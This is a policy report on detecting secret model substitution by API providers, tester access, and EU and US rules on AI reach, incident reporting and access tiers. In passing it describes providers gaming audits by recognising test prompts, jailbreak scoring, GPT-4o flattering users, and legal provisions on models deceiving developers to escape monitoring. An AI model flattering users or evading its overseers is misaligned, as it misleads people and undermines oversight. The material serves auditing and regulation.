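A tester can sometimes tell from an API's output text alone whether it runs the advertised model. Most research on this concerns companies that host open-weight models and could save money through model substitution, which means secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model.

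A dishonest provider could try to recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) analysed this tactic and others, such as randomly mixing answers from two models, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They found that statistical comparisons of the text worked against some tactics but not others. The probabilities a model gives to its words were stronger evidence, but testers can use them only if the API returns them.

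*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary prompts because they are harder to recognise as tests. For each prompt, the tester runs the genuine model many times, scores its answers and checks where the API's answer ranks among them. If the API runs the same model in the same way, every rank is equally likely. If the API's answers rank mostly near the top or the bottom, the model or the way it is run differs.

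But honest providers also run the same model differently. They may add a system prompt, discourage repetition, or change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate such choices from substitution. Their method gives each response a score

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where the sums cover all the tokens in the response. Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gives it. Hₜ is the surprisal the genuine model would produce on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. Answers from the genuine model should mostly score near zero, while another model's answer may contain words the genuine one would rarely choose, which raises z.

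The method first finds the temperature at which the scores of all responses sum to nearly zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, because they tend to shift all responses together. It then counts the responses that still score above 3. The threshold for this count comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they classified as honest, and the method falsely flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. They also simulated providers that replaced 10% of answers. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in API charges, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Zhu and colleagues' rank test and an older method detected none of the substitutions in the main comparisons, although Mei and colleagues had adapted both to their set of legitimate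 configurations.

The method still misses some substitutions. In one setting, the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, generated a quarter of the long responses. The method detected this at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests. In audits of a provider that openly added its own system prompt, the method raised a flag 79% of the time with short responses and 99% with long ones. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the provider what it is running, but doesn't prove deception.

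These limits matter a great deal for consumer chatbots because the test requires the genuine model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish for their main models. A tester could compare Claude's app with the API model of the same name, but the app's system prompt alone might make the answers differ. For closed models, testers therefore depend mostly on the provider's own labels, which can be easy to miss. For example, Claude Code recorded Fable 5's fallbacks in a separate log, so Agents' Last Exam had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

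### What testers need and what companies provide

Outside tests can lead to improvements. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German, but that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continued testing so that the public can understand and have a say in how AI affects politics.

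To repeat tests of the app, researchers need accounts on each plan, including the free one, and permission to automate the tests. Anyone can try a few prompts by hand, but a tester who sends hundreds of slightly different prompts may look like an attacker and lose the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls on companies to protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action and account suspension.

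OpenAI and Anthropic let users find out which model wrote an answer, but their labels leave out some things a tester would want to know, such as changes to the system prompt used with web search. Anthropic defended its hidden safeguard by citing the risk that people would probe a visible one. That risk is a reason to be careful with details of how a classifier works, but it hardly applies to telling users that a different model answered.

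Companies share much less data on use, and Anthropic's research pilot provided only summaries of conversations. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold transcripts, but a much weaker one to withhold totals, such as the number of messages each model answered on each plan. An outside tester could multiply these totals by a measured error rate to estimate exposure at least roughly.

Some testers get special access, as Artificial Analysis did before Fable 5's launch and METR does inside Anthropic, but it comes with conditions. Early access lets testers find faults before customers encounter them, but the company chooses who gets it and may allow little time. Anthropic's security reasons for retaining data make sense for unknown customers, but much less for an established tester such as ARC Prize. The company has since relaxed its data retention rule for eligible customers.

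### A protocol for tests that others can interpret

Testers can already record most of what readers need to interpret a result. The date matters even if the model's name stays the same. Fortune (2025) describes research led by Sarah Cen in which the traits that chatbots associated with US presidential candidates shifted during the 2024 campaign. Account history may matter too. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers were studying how answers differ between users but thought it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

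Repeating a question shows whether a fault is occasional or constant, but it isn't a substitute for asking more questions. If a tester asks Q different questions R times each, the standard error of the overall error rate is

√[(B + W/R) / Q]

where B is the variance of the error rates between questions and W is the average variance between repeats of the same question. Suppose a fifth of the questions go wrong half the time and the rest never do, so the true error rate is 10%. Then B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. Asking 200 questions once gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Asking each of them five times reduces it to 1.6, while asking 1,000 different questions once reduces it to 0.9.

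The table sets out what to record, with a voting test as the example.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Free, paid or signed out, and any limit reached | Free account, no limit reached |
| Surface | App, website or API, with the tools and harness | Website, web search on |
| Date | Day and time of every answer | 12 to 16 October, before a new voting feature |
| Version | Model named for each answer, reasoning level, any system prompt the tester added | Default model and settings, nothing added |
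| Region | Location and language | Arizona, in English and Spanish |
| Account history | Age of the account, stored memories, earlier chats | New account, memory off |
| Repeats | Number of questions and of repeats for each | 300 questions, three times each, always in a new chat |
| Refusals | Number of refusals and fallbacks, and the score under each treatment | Scores with fallback answers kept, counted as failures and left out |

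## How laws and voluntary commitments treat reach and access

A government can require a company to disclose how many people use each of its models, which outside testers can't do. So far, few AI laws depend on that number. Most apply to a model because of its capabilities or the computing power used to train it, and the main duties they impose apply before release.

| Trigger | Rule | Threshold | Position in early December 2026 |
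|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute or capability | EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or equivalent capabilities | In force |
| Training compute and revenue | California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| Training compute and revenue | New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
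| Number of users | EU Digital Services Act | 45 million a month in the EU | ChatGPT's extra duties start in January 2027 |
| Number of business users and end-users | EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 businesses; no figure for end-users | The Commission can use it to designate a model |
| Type of user | US export controls | Nationality | Lifted from Fable 5 on 30 June |
| Use inside the company | SB 53 | Same as for SB 53 above | In force |

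### User numbers in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers those with an average of at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These duties begin only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the service.

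On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's strictest digital safety rules, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly users, three and a half times the threshold for designation, according to the Commission's list of designated services, compared with 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google Search. No other chatbot is listed under its own name, although the Commission has been investigating Grok as part of X since January.

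The 159.1 million users are only those who use ChatGPT's search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web, so it is uncertain whether the designation covers ordinary chat. The DSA clearly applies if someone asks about a painkiller and ChatGPT looks it up, but OpenAI could argue that it doesn't apply when the model answers from what it learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment.

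OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will then have to assess and reduce risks to minors, mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights, among others, and submit to independent audits. Article 34, in FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires an assessment at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study the risks, and that data might give outside testers some of the usage totals they lack.

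### User numbers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models as well as the products built on them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact.

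Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its test results. The other two concern reach. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes the Act online, gives them as follows:

- (f) whether the model has "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach", as the Act presumes once "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union" have access to it;
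- (g) "the number of registered end-users".

The business threshold is low for a large provider. OpenAI counts 2.5 million businesses among its users worldwide. If only 1% of them were in the EU, a model open to all of them would reach 25,000 businesses there, two and a half times the threshold. The Act sets no number for end-users, and the word "registered" excludes people who use ChatGPT without an account.

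These criteria matter little for the largest models, which are already in the class because of their training compute. They could matter more for the small models that serve most free users. Companies rarely publish training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether a model such as GPT-6 Luna exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

Designating a model as posing systemic risk mainly because of its user numbers might face a legal challenge. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which suggests that a widely used model without such capabilities doesn't qualify. But one of the Act's recitals says that a model should count if it has such capabilities *or* a significant impact due to its reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research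 centre, concludes that using reach as a criterion is legally feasible.

### Monitoring and incident reports after release

Companies whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. These duties began on 2 August 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) says the Commission can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that were already on the market.

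The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. It postponed a separate set of duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). It also gave the AI Office sole oversight of systems that a company builds on its own model, and of systems inside very large platforms and search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). ChatGPT falls into both categories. If a pharmacy built a chatbot on OpenAI's API, a national authority would presumably supervise the chatbot while the AI Office supervised the model.

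A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet their duties for models with systemic risk. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code requires companies that sign to do a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. They also promise to keep monitoring the model after release and to run lighter tests at "trigger points" they choose themselves. The code suggests basing these on factors such as time, training compute or user access.

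The code also sets deadlines for incident reports, and BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the two shortest. Companies must keep the reports for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
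| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours |

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, defines an incident more narrowly than the EU does. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

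None of these definitions depends on how many people encountered a fault. If the rules had been in force when GPT-4o began to flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to report this in the EU only if it knew that the flattery had led to a death, serious harm to someone's health or another listed outcome. In California, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it at all. A rule based on severity makes sense for emergencies, but it doesn't give regulators the behaviour rates or message counts they would need to notice a mild fault that affects millions of people.

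### Use inside the company

A developer's staff often use a model for weeks before customers do, and the AI Act only partly covers that period. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions (amended text, Osborne Clarke). But a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be well before release. Companies that sign the code must also plan for the models they are developing or using. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code's duty to track and report incidents lasts for a model's whole lifecycle.

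SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers. It must assess those risks before using a model extensively inside the company. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, including on internal use.

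During a pause like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, a company's staff might keep using a model that the public can't. The European duties tied to market release wouldn't begin, but the company would still have to submit the Californian summary. The office receives it confidentially, so the public may learn little from it.

### Control over access in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June 2026. One provision set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle software vulnerabilities. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later was based on export controls rather than the order.

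When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test both the models and their safeguards before broad release. Anthropic also complained that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. It proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others can learn the technique. Such a scale might have prevented the June suspension if Anthropic is right that the Amazon jailbreak added nothing to what weaker models could do, though a company that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores.

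On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and until then it is hard to say what the auditors will check.

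Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
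| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In the 18 months before December 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default to GPT-6.2. The models that prompted the draft would therefore probably be out of use by the time those measures applied.

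### A worked case: free users get a paid capability

Suppose a large developer has an agent that can browse the web and buy things, and that only subscribers can use it. The developer then opens it to free users without changing the model, the system prompt or the safeguards. On the invented service with 5 million paying and 95 million free users, the number of people who can use the agent rises from 5 million to 100 million.

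| Rule | New assessment | New report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | None specifically for this change | None |
| EU code of practice | A light test if the company chose user access as a trigger point; a full assessment if the old one no longer holds | An updated model report in the second case |
| DSA, for a designated service | Required in advance if a "critical impact" is likely; otherwise part of the yearly assessment | None specifically for this change |
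| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None, unless the company's own framework promises one | None, unless the company changes its framework |
| White House accord | None known | None known |
| The three proposals in Congress | Not law | Not law |

The AI Act has little effect when a developer extends a model from subscribers to free users. It defines "placing on the market" as "the first making available" of a model in the EU, and supply counts "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The developer therefore placed the model on the market when subscribers got it. Its general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks continues, but adding free users doesn't start a new procedure.

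The code of practice could have more effect. It requires a company to update its report on a model when there are reasonable grounds to think the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for instance because the model's use has changed materially. Giving twenty times as many people access to an agent could well qualify. But the company makes that judgement first, and it could argue that its original assessment already assumed wide use.

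For ChatGPT, the DSA is the law most likely to require an assessment in advance, though only from January 2027. OpenAI could argue that it had already deployed the agent to subscribers, so opening it to everyone isn't "deploying" a functionality. The Commission could reply that Article 34 also covers risks from "the use made of" a service, and that this use changes greatly when free users arrive. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, since the regime depends on the number of users. OpenAI might also argue that a shopping agent isn't part of its search engine.

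If the developer isn't yet designated, the free plan could bring it over the threshold, but the duties wouldn't apply immediately. Services have to update their user figures at least every six months, and a designated service has four months to comply, according to the European Commission. Ten months could therefore pass before the first assessment, plus the time the Commission needs to decide. The Commission revokes a designation only after a full year below 45 million users, so a brief fall in use wouldn't end the duties.

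In California, the developer would have to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It would not have to publish one for making the same model free, even though this would expose many more people to the model's mistakes. If it gave free users a new frontier model that made fewer mistakes, it would have to publish a report.

Other changes to access get even less attention. OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats in August 2026, which could increase the number of messages without adding users, so a threshold based on monthly users wouldn't capture the increase. A higher default reasoning level might count under the code, which mentions the computing a model uses to answer as a possible trigger point, but the company again decides whether to use that trigger point.

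### Proposals to tie safeguards to scale

Röttger and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with bias, propose measuring reach directly. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation may sway few of the people who ask about regulation, but could shift public opinion if millions ask. The researchers don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think it is almost certainly causing harm already through ordinary use, so tests for dangerous capabilities won't find that harm.

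Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a model through an app or API report each month how many EU users sent it more than a set number of requests. Regulators would add up the figures for each model across all the companies that offer it. The totals would include people who use Claude through Amazon as well as through Anthropic, and people who use an open-weight model through any of several hosts. Röttger and colleagues expect that companies below a threshold in the thousands of users could be exempt, which would leave hundreds that had to report. A model's reach would become relevant to its legal status only when it had perhaps millions of users.

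Public data such as downloads or search trends don't show how many people use a model in a given month, so they can't replace these reports. Surveys can't replace them either, since most people don't know which model version they are using.

The proposal would fill a gap, but it measures only the number of people (N in the exposure formula). It leaves out the number of messages and the behaviour rate, so it can't show how often people encounter a behaviour. It also counts each model separately, although models are soon replaced. GPT-5.6 Luna became the free default in August 2026, and OpenAI announced its successor for October, so regulators would have received about two monthly figures for it. Adding up the figures for successive models in the same product would help.

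Reporting should cost companies little, because most already track their users. The duties that could follow would cost more. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a reach criterion would bring in more companies, might draw attention away from the most dangerous capabilities, and would require regulators to have expertise in both bias and security. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted narrower coverage. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold. A separate, lighter set of duties for widely used models would answer much of this objection, since a company can measure how often its chatbot gives wrong doses without very strict security.

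Toh and Jain start with the user, proposing a three-tiered accessibility model in which regulators would decide who may use which systems.

| Tier | Systems | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Deliberately limited in capability | Anyone, even anonymously; open weights |
| 2. Exploration | Below the frontier | Registered users, with identity checks and monitoring for the stronger systems |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable | Vetted organisations and purposes; full logging; no public weights |

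A regulator would rate each system on four axes: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). Each axis gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one applies:

T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}

The rule prevents a developer from getting a powerful system into a lower tier by calling it educational. It also makes the scheme very strict for agents. Toh and Jain would push a system towards the third tier if it works for long periods with authority to act for its user. OpenAI's dots fit that description, and since December 2026 anyone who pays $20 a month can use them. If a regulator put dots in the third tier, most of those subscribers would lose them. In the worked case, free users would never have got the agent, and individual subscribers might not have either.

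Toh and Jain also set a limit on how widely a developer may offer a system. The limit falls as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and rises as the system proves safer. They specify only these directions, so a regulator can't use the formula to decide whether a given agent should reach 5 million people or 100 million. In their account, wide access is dangerous because it weakens control over a system. They don't separately count how many people encounter a fault, so a mildly biased chatbot with a billion users could stay in the first tier.

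Vetting users on this scale would also be expensive. Anthropic's strictest tiers for cybersecurity work cover a limited number of organisations, yet its reviews were taking longer than the two-week target. A scheme for ordinary businesses would need far more reviewers, and the companies would have to store far more identity documents, which could be stolen.

Large firms could bear these costs more easily than small ones, and would also qualify more easily as vetted organisations. Toh and Jain admit that restricting the best models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They hope that a broad second tier and access for outside auditors would limit the damage. These measures would help researchers who can work with slightly weaker models, but not a start-up whose established competitor has the strongest one.

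Open-weight models are the hardest case for both proposals. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A 2024 US government report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish the strongest models anyway and that weights leak, so their scheme would make this rarer but not stop it. Röttger and colleagues would count people who use an open model through a hosting company but not those who run it privately, who they assume are too few to matter. That is probably right for bias, which needs a large audience, but a single private copy without safeguards could be enough for a cyberattack.
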